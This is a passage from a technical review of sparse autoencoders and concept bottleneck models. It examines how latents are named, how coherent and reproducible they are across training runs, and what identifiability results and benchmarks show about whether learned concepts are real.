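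Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss rather than the rule for selecting latents. They put the latents in a fixed order and divide them into groups. The first group has to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two groups together, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors. If the first group in the example contained only "stripes", a code of 3, 1 and 0 would have an error of 1 for the first reconstruction and 0 for the full one. Since early latents take part in every reconstruction, they tend to learn general concepts, while later ones can specialise. This is meant to stop large dictionaries from breaking general concepts into special cases. However, the full reconstruction is slightly worse, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse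 Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the design doesn't guarantee the same latents in another training run.

### A classifier built on named latents

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder as the concept layer of a classifier. They started with CLIP, whose image and text encoders are trained together to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The largest CLIP version they used represents an image as a vector of 768 numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 latents, eight times as many, to reconstruct these vectors for about three million web images.

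Next, they named the latents. Each latent's dictionary direction lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so they ran the 20,000 most common English words through the text encoder and gave each latent the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to its direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then froze the autoencoder and trained a linear classifier on its code, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. The same 6,144 concepts can be used for any classification task by training a new classifier.

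With a medium-sized CLIP encoder, the model classified 79.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's vectors directly. This similar accuracy is only weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because the autoencoder is trained to preserve the information in those vectors, whatever the individual latents mean.

A test on Waterbirds-100 gives more direct evidence about the names. In its training photographs, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier can succeed by looking at the background. The test photographs also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Rao and colleagues trained a version with five concepts per class, then kept only the concepts related to birds. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land. Removing the bird concepts and keeping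 the others lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were therefore good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, which is a much coarser task than telling a striped chest from a spotted one.

The code is less sparse than the name of the method suggests. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1,257 latents in the 6,144-latent model were ever active on CUB, but that an average photograph activated 615 of them, about half. An explanation that lists the five largest contributions leaves out hundreds of smaller ones, which together could matter more than those five.

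A more recent pipeline, *Concepts from Representations*, uses language models for more of the steps. A multimodal model describes the features in each latent's top images that help to identify the class, and a language model condenses these descriptions into candidate concepts. The language model then scores the candidates, and is prompted to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help to distinguish the classes and do not describe a shortcut such as the background. An algorithm repeatedly picks the remaining concept that most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors, skipping any that is a linear combination of those already chosen.

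The pipeline then drops the latents. It expresses each image vector as a weighted sum of a few of the chosen concepts' *text* vectors, discards the remainder and uses each weight as that concept's score. The autoencoder thus only helps choose the vocabulary. Accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original vectors. Filtering out the word "water" doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores water, because the text vector for "webbed feet" may point partly in the same direction.

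### What the names are based on

As with SENN, people can name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Rao and colleagues checked their automatic names by showing people the top images for latents whose directions had a high, medium or low similarity to the assigned word. They asked whether the images had something in common and whether the word described it. People found the latents more consistent than CLIP's own neurons. Latents with lower similarity were less consistent, and some in the lowest group did not seem to correspond to any concept. Others showed a clear concept but had the wrong name.

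The nearest-word method always returns a word, however poor the match. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two latents for bridges were named "prague" and "lisbon". When they added more specific terms, the same latents were named "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". In one explanation, a latent named "toaster" counted towards the class "junkyard", apparently because of a corroded surface. The method also compares words only with the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction, and ignores the encoder, which determines when the latent is active.

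Rao and colleagues also compared named latents with human labels in a dataset of scene attributes. They divided the number of labels that the model and the annotators shared by the number that either had used. The overlap was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% for prompting CLIP with each attribute directly.

With 100,000 latents, inspecting each one by hand is impractical. The most common approach, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, is to give the inputs that activate a latent to a language model, the "explainer", and ask for a description of what they have in common. A second model can then test the description by using it to predict which inputs in a new mixture activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

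This is a better test than looking at top examples, since a description has to work on inputs that the explainer was not given. But the score depends on which images are in the test. Suppose a latent is active only for sparrows, which appear in one image in 1,000, and the explainer labels it "bird". The test uses 50 images that activate the latent and 50 random ones, two of which show other birds. The second model is wrong only about those two, so the label scores 98%. Yet if 4% of all images show birds, only one bird image in 40 activates the latent. A test with many images of other birds would have shown that the label is too broad. Dictionaries can also score high without much learning. Korznikov and colleagues got 0.87 from dictionaries that they kept close to random directions, compared with 0.90 from fully trained ones.

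### How a plausible name can still be wrong

Top examples don't show a latent's weaker activations, which are usually far more numerous and which the classifier still includes in its sums. Even if the 20 images that activate a latent most strongly all show striped chests, the latent may also activate weakly on fences and window blinds.

A latent can also be inactive for inputs that fit its name. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent was active for "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive for "Lily" because a new latent represented that name instead. The name "female words" still fits the corresponding latent's top examples, so a user could wrongly conclude from its inactivity for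 "Lily" that the model doesn't treat Lily as female.

Rewording an input can also deactivate a latent. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent that was active for one text stayed active for a paraphrase. Common latents nearly always did. Rare latents, those active for between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, stayed active less often, and their rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and k grew with it.

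To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues trained every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare latents by almost 15 percentage points on average, while dictionary size made little difference. With a larger k, more latents have values close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. A latent can therefore switch off because another latent's value rose slightly, even if its own value is unchanged. Reconstruction improved over the same range of k, so tuning k for reconstruction would have favored the less dependable latents. Some rare latents may legitimately respond to wording rather than meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and a paraphrase should switch those off.

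### Bottlenecks whose names come first

A label-free bottleneck avoids the naming problem by choosing the names first. A language model lists visible properties that should help tell the classes apart, such as "black beak" or "rounded head" for birds. CLIP or a similar model then estimates how well each phrase fits each image. These estimates replace human concept labels, so people only have to label the classes.

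Here the concept's name is certain, but it is unclear what the score responds to. Rao and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance whether the image encoder can detect the listed properties. Some of these properties are not visible, such as the taste of food and the behaviour of birds, both mentioned in *Concepts from Representations*. CLIP may also detect things that are absent from the image, which *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as a known tendency to hallucinate objects when comparing text with images.

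Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tested whether the scores depend on the right part of the image. They drew a box around each bird's wing, beak or other named part, blacked out the box and computed the score again. On CUB, the scores of LfCBM, a standard label-free model, kept 87% of their value on average, and those of VLG-CBM, a later model trained with boxes from an object detector, kept 90%. If a model relied on the beak to detect a "black beak", its score should have fallen much more when the beak was hidden. For LfCBM, the average drop was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies that a typical score fell from about 0.86 to 0.75 and the model still detected the concept.

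Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, interpret these figures as evidence of insensitivity to the concept's region, which seems right. This is probably because the rest of the bird remains visible. Someone who recognises the species can infer the colour of its beak, and so can a model. Its score for beak colour may then be accurate, but the explanation "this species, because of a black beak" reverses the model's reasoning, which went from species to beak colour.

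The problem extends beyond birds, though its size varies. VLG-CBM's scores kept almost 99% of their value on animal photographs from ImageNet, and LfCBM's kept 81% on photographs of skin disease, where the box covered the lesion. Jeon and colleagues built a model that learns a typical image feature for each concept and encourages the concept's score to depend on regions that match that feature. It lowered the share of the score kept on CUB only to 79%.

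They then used GPT-4o, a multimodal model, to check whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were in the picture. On CUB, it judged that 45% of LfCBM's top concepts were present, compared with 68% of VLG-CBM's and 77% of their own model's. VLG-CBM's top concepts were thus present more often than LfCBM's, but its scores depended less on the regions where those concepts appeared.

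### CBM-Bench on learned concepts

Alshami and colleagues compared five bottlenecks that need no human concept labels. Discover-then-Name and two Matryoshka designs, MSAE and CFM, use sparse autoencoders. D-CBM instead groups similar image segments into concepts, and SALF-CBM uses CLIP to locate concepts within an image.

Their measure of semantic coherence tests whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image in which the concept is active, an attribution method estimates which regions contributed to the concept's score. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, turns those regions into a vector, and the coherence is the average cosine similarity between the vectors. Coherence was low for all five models, and lowest on datasets with small labelled parts. The Matryoshka models did better on average, but MSAE's concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly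 coherent, so the average is a poor guide to how coherent any single concept is.

The clearest figures come from 5,000 everyday photographs in the COCO dataset, many of which show several objects. The last column gives the share of concepts whose top images split into distinct visual groups.

| Model | Type | Mean coherence | Concepts with several visual groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAE | Matryoshka SAE | 0.349 | 39.5% |
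| CFM | Matryoshka SAE | 0.267 | 33.1% |
| D-CBM | Grouped segments | 0.194 | 38.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | ReLU SAE | 0.185 | 61.7% |
| SALF-CBM | CLIP with localisation | 0.160 | 65.2% |

Differences other than the Matryoshka structure may explain part of these results. CFM uses a different image encoder from Discover-then-Name and keeps location information that most of the other models discard. MSAE activates 256 latents per image instead of about 615, so its average includes fewer weak activations. D-CBM and SALF-CBM score every concept for every image, so their coherence scores include images where the concept is barely present. Two of the benchmark's authors also helped to develop CFM.

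Coherence can't show whether a concept has one meaning or several, so Alshami and colleagues used two further measures, both based on the 15 images with the highest scores for a concept. The first, concept polysemantic entropy, is an earlier method. It cuts out the regions that contributed most, has a vision-language model describe each in a short phrase, and merges equivalent phrases. The entropy is high if the descriptions are spread over many phrases. The second, the visual polysemanticity score, which they introduced, represents the regions as DINOv2 vectors, sorts them into two to six clusters, and counts the concept as having several meanings if the clusters are well separated.

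The two measures gave opposite results. By the language-based measure, all five models had concepts with many meanings, and CFM and MSAE were among the worst. By the visual measure, CFM and MSAE were the best on the three main datasets, and at a strict threshold for separation, most concepts in every model had a single meaning.

Alshami and colleagues blame the language-based measure. Cutting out regions depends on an arbitrary threshold and can leave fragments that are hard to describe, and words can miss fine visual distinctions. Suppose 15 fragments show the same brown streaks, and the vision-language model labels five of them "feathers", five "bark" and five "fur". The entropy is high, even though the latent responds to a single texture. Conversely, if a latent responds to both construction cranes and the birds, the word "crane" covers both, and only the visual measure finds two groups.

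But the visual measure can also fail, because it looks for separate clusters, and 15 images with nothing in common may not form any. It would then treat the concept as having one meaning, while the language-based measure would correctly give it a high entropy. This could explain why a concept has low coherence but a good visual score. Another possible explanation is that the concept's top 15 images are consistent but the images that activate it more weakly are not, since coherence covers all the images in which the concept is active.

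Alshami and colleagues tested which measure is closer to human judgement by having 45 people judge highlighted image regions for 60 concepts. The visual measure had a correlation of 0.51 with these judgements, and the language-based one had a correlation of 0.18. This favours the visual measure, though the study did not establish that the difference was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.51 also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how people ranked the concepts.

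## Why training does not settle on one set of concepts

Names and coherence scores describe the latents of one trained autoencoder. A second training run on the same data may produce different latents with equally plausible names, so a user has no reason to trust one explanation over the other. This happens partly because many different codes satisfy the training objective equally well, and partly because a wrong code sometimes scores better on that objective than the right one.

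### What reconstruction leaves open

Apart from a constant, the decoder of a sparse autoencoder computes Dz, where z is the code and the columns of D are the dictionary directions. Let A be any invertible matrix, which is a reversible way of mixing the latents. Then

Dz = (DA⁻¹)(Az).

The mixed code Az and the adjusted dictionary DA⁻¹ give the same reconstruction of every input as the original pair, so the reconstruction error cannot be used to choose between them. Suppose one latent measures a striped chest and another a white throat, and A replaces them with their sum and their difference. A bird that scored 0.9 and 0.8 now scores 1.7 and 0.1. The decoder can recover the original scores from these two numbers, but neither number measures a property that people have a word for.

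Reconstruction determines at most the subspace that the dictionary spans, meaning all the vectors that its directions can combine to form. A dictionary with thousands of latents usually spans the whole space, and the subspace then gives no information about the concepts. Reconstruction therefore does not provide identifiability, which holds when the data and the objective determine one solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents.

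Making the latents statistically independent, as the variational autoencoder in DiSENN tries to do, is not enough to make them identifiable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem assumes that two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, such as an object's size and angle, generate the data. Infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every latent and still give the latents the same distribution as the original factors.

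The simplest case is a pair of independent, normally distributed factors with equal spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, even though rotation can mix the two factors. The theorem extends this to distributions that are not round. A decoder that first reverses the mixing produces exactly the same images, so images alone can't identify which set of factors generated them. The result concerns arbitrary data, so a method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit a particular dataset, but whether they do can't be checked from the images alone.

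Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six settings of each, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images with known true factors. They scored how cleanly each model separated the factors. The method explained 37% of the variation in the scores, and the method and setting together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and it often let a run with a bad setting score higher than a run with a good one. No label-free measure, such as the reconstruction error, reliably identified the good runs.

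Training can settle on one set of concepts if it has a little extra information. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) trained models on pairs of images that share some factors, such as two frames from a video of a robot arm. If one joint moves between the frames, only one latent changes in a code that separates the factors, while every latent changes in a code that mixes them. They proved that any model that reproduces the distribution of such pairs must recover the true factors, though it may order them differently and measure each on a different scale.

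The proof assumes unlimited data, independent factors and a smooth, reversible relation between factors and images. It also assumes that the model is given the number of factors that differ within a pair, though not which ones, and that each factor is sometimes the only one held constant in both of two random pairs. The practical version estimates the number of differing factors from the data. It separated the factors reliably across more than 15,000 models and five sets of images. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) developed a general theory of when such hints are sufficient, covering labels for only some factors, pairs that match in a factor, and rankings.

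### What sparsity adds, and where it misleads

Sparse autoencoders normally train on unpaired, unlabelled activations, so they rely on sparsity to choose among the possible codes. Suppose a layer has two perpendicular concept directions, and an input contains only the first concept, at strength 1. Its code is (1, 0), with an L1 penalty of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the code to (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the input perfectly, but the penalty is lower with the original axes, so sparsity can separate concepts that reconstruction alone would leave mixed.

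The same penalty favors the wrong latents if the two concepts always occur together. Separate latents have the code (1, 1) and a penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the concepts has a value, and therefore a penalty, of 1.41. Counting active latents instead of adding up their values also favors the single latent. More training doesn't help, because the data never contain one concept without the other.

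Merging two concepts can lower the sparsity penalty even when they often occur separately. An autoencoder with a spare latent can keep one latent for each concept and use the spare for the combination. The penalty is still 1 for inputs with one concept, but it falls from 2 to 1.41 for inputs with both. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. The larger dictionary gives a sparser code but has no separate latent for "blue".

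A latent in a small dictionary can also split into several narrower latents in a larger one, an effect called splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Splitting can make latents more precise, but it can't produce every concept. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in essence, a group of ReLU latents that must all be active can't pick out a concept exactly if any other input lies between examples of that concept. If the activations for sparrows lie in the middle of those for other birds, no such group can exactly pick out "birds other than sparrows", however large the dictionary.

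Absorption affects pairs of concepts where one implies the other. Every sparrow is a bird, so separate latents for "bird" and "sparrow" are both active for a sparrow, and the sparsity penalty is 2. If the direction of the "sparrow" latent includes the "bird" direction, that latent can represent both concepts with a penalty of 1.41. The "bird" latent is then inactive for sparrows but still active for gulls and owls. This happened to the latent for female words that was inactive for "Lily". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the similar example of a latent for words starting with L that may not be active for "lion", which has its own latent. An absorbed concept is especially misleading in an explanation because its name fits every input that activates it.

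Hedging happens when an autoencoder has too few latents in its dictionary or can activate too few at once. Suppose an autoencoder may use only one latent per input, half the inputs contain concept A alone, and the other half contain A and B together, all at strength 1. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs the first half perfectly but misses B in the second half, for an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards B lowers the average error to 0.19. Training therefore favors the tilted latent, even though it responds to B as well as A.

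Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, produced hedging in artificial data with known concept directions. Their smallest dataset had five perpendicular concepts, each present in 40% of the inputs, so an average input contained two. The first concept tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder that kept an average of two latents per input learned all five directions exactly. When they started an autoencoder from the correct dictionary but let it keep only 1.8 latents on average, training mixed some of the first concept into each of the other four latents.

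When the first concept tended to be absent when the others were present, training instead subtracted some of it from their latents. Most pairs of unrelated topics in ordinary text follow this pattern. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

They next used 50 concepts, with an average of 11 in each input. An autoencoder that kept 11 latents recovered the concepts. One that kept 18 mixed some concepts together but still got many right, while one that kept five got every latent wrong. Yet the one that kept five had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also proved that when the limit is below the true number of concepts per input, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, meaning that some small change to it always improves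 the reconstruction. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, and by that standard they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Nobody knows how many concepts an average input to a real network contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number of active latents that makes the dictionary directions least similar to one another. This method found the true number in their artificial data. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, it selected roughly the number at which latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use keep too few latents active. But Huang and colleagues found that rare latents in GPT-2 became more sensitive to paraphrase as more latents were allowed to be active, so the setting that separates concepts best may not give the most reliable latents.

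### When training does find the true directions

Dictionary learning can therefore recover the right concepts only under certain conditions. The activations must be sums of concept directions, with few concepts present at once and no two directions too similar. The concepts must occur in enough different combinations that separate directions do better than a merged one. The dictionary must be large enough, and the sparsity setting must suit the data. Training also needs enough examples and must reach the best solution, not just a good one. In the data model common in the dictionary-learning literature, each concept is on or off independently of the others, which excludes the hierarchies and correlations that cause absorption and hedging.

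Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, restored those hierarchies and correlations in artificial data that otherwise meet the assumption that concepts are directions. They placed 16,384 concepts in a 768-dimensional space and arranged 10,880 of them in trees. A concept in a tree could be present only if its parent was, just as a golden retriever must be a dog. Concepts with the same parent excluded each other, as two breeds of dog would. Each input contained 34 concepts on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, because they think real dictionaries also have fewer latents than the network has concepts.

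Each latent's score was its F1 for detecting the concept whose direction was most similar to its own. The Matryoshka autoencoder did best, with a mean F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. When more latents were allowed to be active, they missed fewer inputs that contained their concepts but also responded to more inputs that didn't.

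The best reconstructions came from a Matching Pursuit autoencoder, but its latents matched the true concepts poorly. This autoencoder selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the input. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the concept directions closer together, its reconstructions improved while its latents became less accurate, apparently because it had learned to use chance overlaps between directions.

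Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that these failures come from the autoencoders and their training, because the data satisfy the assumption behind the method. This is fair, though the test has one latent for every four concepts, which makes hedging more likely. Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery on artificial data, but neither test shows how well the assumption holds for a real network, where nobody has a list of the true concepts.

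### Training again from another seed

Without such a list, researchers can still check whether two training runs produce the same concepts. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two runs used the same eight billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

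Two autoencoders don't list their latents in the same order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent with exactly one in the other dictionary, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

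Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Descriptions of these unmatched latents tended to predict their activity less well, but some were quite specific. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar latent in a second dictionary had nothing to do with court cases. A sensible description is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same concept.

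Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 autoencoders that had a matching latent, meaning one with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%, but few latents were near the average. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% had a match in at most 5% of them.

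The 30% and 0.75 figures both measure how many latents one run can expect to share with another, but they don't conflict, because they come from different matching rules and different experiments. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well as the decoder directions. They also required one-to-one partners, while Gerasimov and colleagues accepted the nearest latent even if several latents had the same nearest neighbour. This second difference matters little, since both teams tried both rules and got almost identical results. The models and dictionaries differed much more. Llama 3 8B is far larger than GPT-2, and its dictionary was eight times as large. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less even on the same model.

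Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the stable latents, those found in nearly every run, with the unstable ones, found in almost none. Stable latents were active more than twice as often. To compensate, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. The kinds of concept also differed. Substrings were mentioned in the automatic descriptions of 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones, while phrases were mentioned for 4% of the unstable latents and 32% of the stable ones. Much of what a second run loses therefore matters little to the model as a whole, though it may still matter for a particular prediction, since an explanation can list a rare latent as its main reason.

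The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Mean active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct at several levels of sparsity. In this comparison, autoencoders that reconstructed their inputs better had less reproducible latents. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

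Within TopK, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. *Sparse but Wrong*, however, recommends more active latents to avoid hedging. The two findings are compatible because a wrong latent can still be reproducible across runs. If two concepts nearly always occur together, training favors merging them in every run. Agreement between seeds therefore rules out some accidents of training, but not a bias that all the runs share.

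### More data and larger dictionaries

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how much data a dictionary needs. They trained autoencoders on samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations, one per token of text, and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference early on and generally very close by 25 million, but the individual latents took much longer to converge. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings matched a latent to the same latent in the reference dictionary. A strict match also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

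| Training activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner means little unless the similarity is high. One latent in a small-sample dictionary responded to the word "average" and the mathematics around it, while its partner in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical formatting and code. Even the strict figures may overstate how much independent runs would share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number. Since latents have no natural order, this suggests that both runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose suspected the same problem in earlier work that matched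 latents across the layers of Gemma 2, because all the dictionaries in the public collection it used had the same seed.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a dictionary trained on a random sample approaches the one trained on all the data as the amount of data grows. One assumption of the proof is identifiability, meaning that all the best solutions have the same directions. More data can reduce sampling error, but if the objective has several equally good solutions, it will still have them with unlimited data.

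Using a larger dictionary doesn't produce a single set of concepts either. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then copied latents one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

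Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smallest dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. So some of the smallest dictionary's errors came from missing concepts, not only from representing concepts too coarsely.

The latents in the larger dictionaries were often combinations of simpler ones. To show this, Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 directions of one dictionary as data and trained a second sparse autoencoder on them, with 2,304 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20%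 for guessing. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance, so the parts leave out much of what the directions contain.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. That is reasonable for a tool, but it makes the explanation of a prediction depend partly on the size the analyst chooses. For the same activations, an analyst using a small dictionary might explain a prediction by "scientist" and "Germany", and one using a large dictionary might explain it by "Einstein".

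### Small changes to the input

Explanations can also change when the dictionary stays the same. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 50 versions of each text, replacing one word with a synonym each time. Across five pairs of model and dictionary, the most active latents for a new version overlapped with those for the original text by only 66% to 73%. Yet none of the individual latents the researchers selected switched on or off.

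The two results are consistent because the selected latents were those with the highest or lowest activations for the original text, and a strongly active latent's activation must drop a lot before it switches off. The turnover is therefore probably among the weakly active latents, as in Huang and colleagues' paraphrase tests. Some turnover is legitimate, since a synonym also changes the text a little. An explanation that lists the few strongest latents should change less under ordinary rewording than one that relies on the full set. However, when Li and colleagues searched for the most damaging single-word replacement, they could switch off about 90% of the selected latents, an attack similar to the one on self-explaining networks.

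### Can several sets of concepts be equally valid?

Two runs can learn different latents without either being wrong. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) point out that some concepts have more than one dimension. In GPT-2, for instance, the reconstructed activations for the days of the week form a circle, according to work that Leask and colleagues cite. Because a circle has no natural starting point, one run might place its latents near Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, and another near Tuesday, Thursday and Sunday. Both could describe the circle equally well, so we should expect latents to change from one seed to the next.

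Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one run rarely matched those of another, but the subspaces they spanned were largely the same. They then built artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 concepts each had their own direction and 20 shared a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The concepts in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders reliably found the plane.

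This shows that shared subspaces can cause instability but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, not that they cause all of it. The subspace in GPT-2 is also much less specific than a plane. By their measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two runs can share a region of about 450 dimensions and still differ in nearly everything of interest within it. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to a latent for country names in court citations, which doesn't look like one arbitrary point on a continuous range.

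Where the argument holds and a concept is a circle or a plane, the meaningful unit is the whole group of latents that covers it, so an explanation should report the group. A statement like "because of latent 412" reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. The dictionary may still be a valid description of the network, even though the names of its individual latents are not facts about the network.

### Making the latents more reproducible

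Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many dictionaries from separate runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and did about as well on a standard set of tests, but contained far fewer unstable latents. A modest number of runs was enough. During the final training, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling also keeps any error that most runs make, including merged concepts.

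Other remedies restrict the dictionary during training. Fel and colleagues (2025) tie each direction to archetypes, which are typical points taken from the data, so that the direction depends less on the random starting weights. But in the artificial case where two concepts always occur together, this could not separate them, because no data point contains only one.

Wang and colleagues (2025) instead order the latents and require the first few, then progressively more, to reconstruct the input on their own, much as a Matryoshka autoencoder does with groups of latents. This removes much of the freedom to mix latents. Replacing two latents with their sum and difference now changes the loss, because the first latent has to reconstruct the input as well as possible alone.

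The order makes the solution more nearly unique but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. In the hedging example, the best single latent was tilted 32 degrees towards B, and training an ordered autoencoder would favour learning exactly that latent first in every run. With hierarchical data, learning the best single latent first can help, because a general concept such as "bird" is often the best first approximation to many inputs. That may be why the Matryoshka design came closest to the true concepts in *SynthSAEBench*, despite its poorer reconstructions.

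## Do learned concepts beat random ones?

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts, so researchers also use other scores, such as how well a latent's description predicts its activity. They can check these scores against a control, a dictionary that could not have learned the concepts because important parts of it are random. If a trained dictionary scores 0.90 and a random one 0.87, only the difference of 0.03 is evidence of learning. If the scores were equal, the trained dictionary might still have learned something that this score can't detect. The comparison also works only if the control really can't learn the concepts.

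### Recovering 3,200 known concepts

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data, where they could compare each dictionary with the true concepts. They drew 3,200 random concept directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each input by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input, so both settings matched the data. A concept counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8. In a random dictionary of this size, the latent closest to a concept would typically reach only about 0.35.

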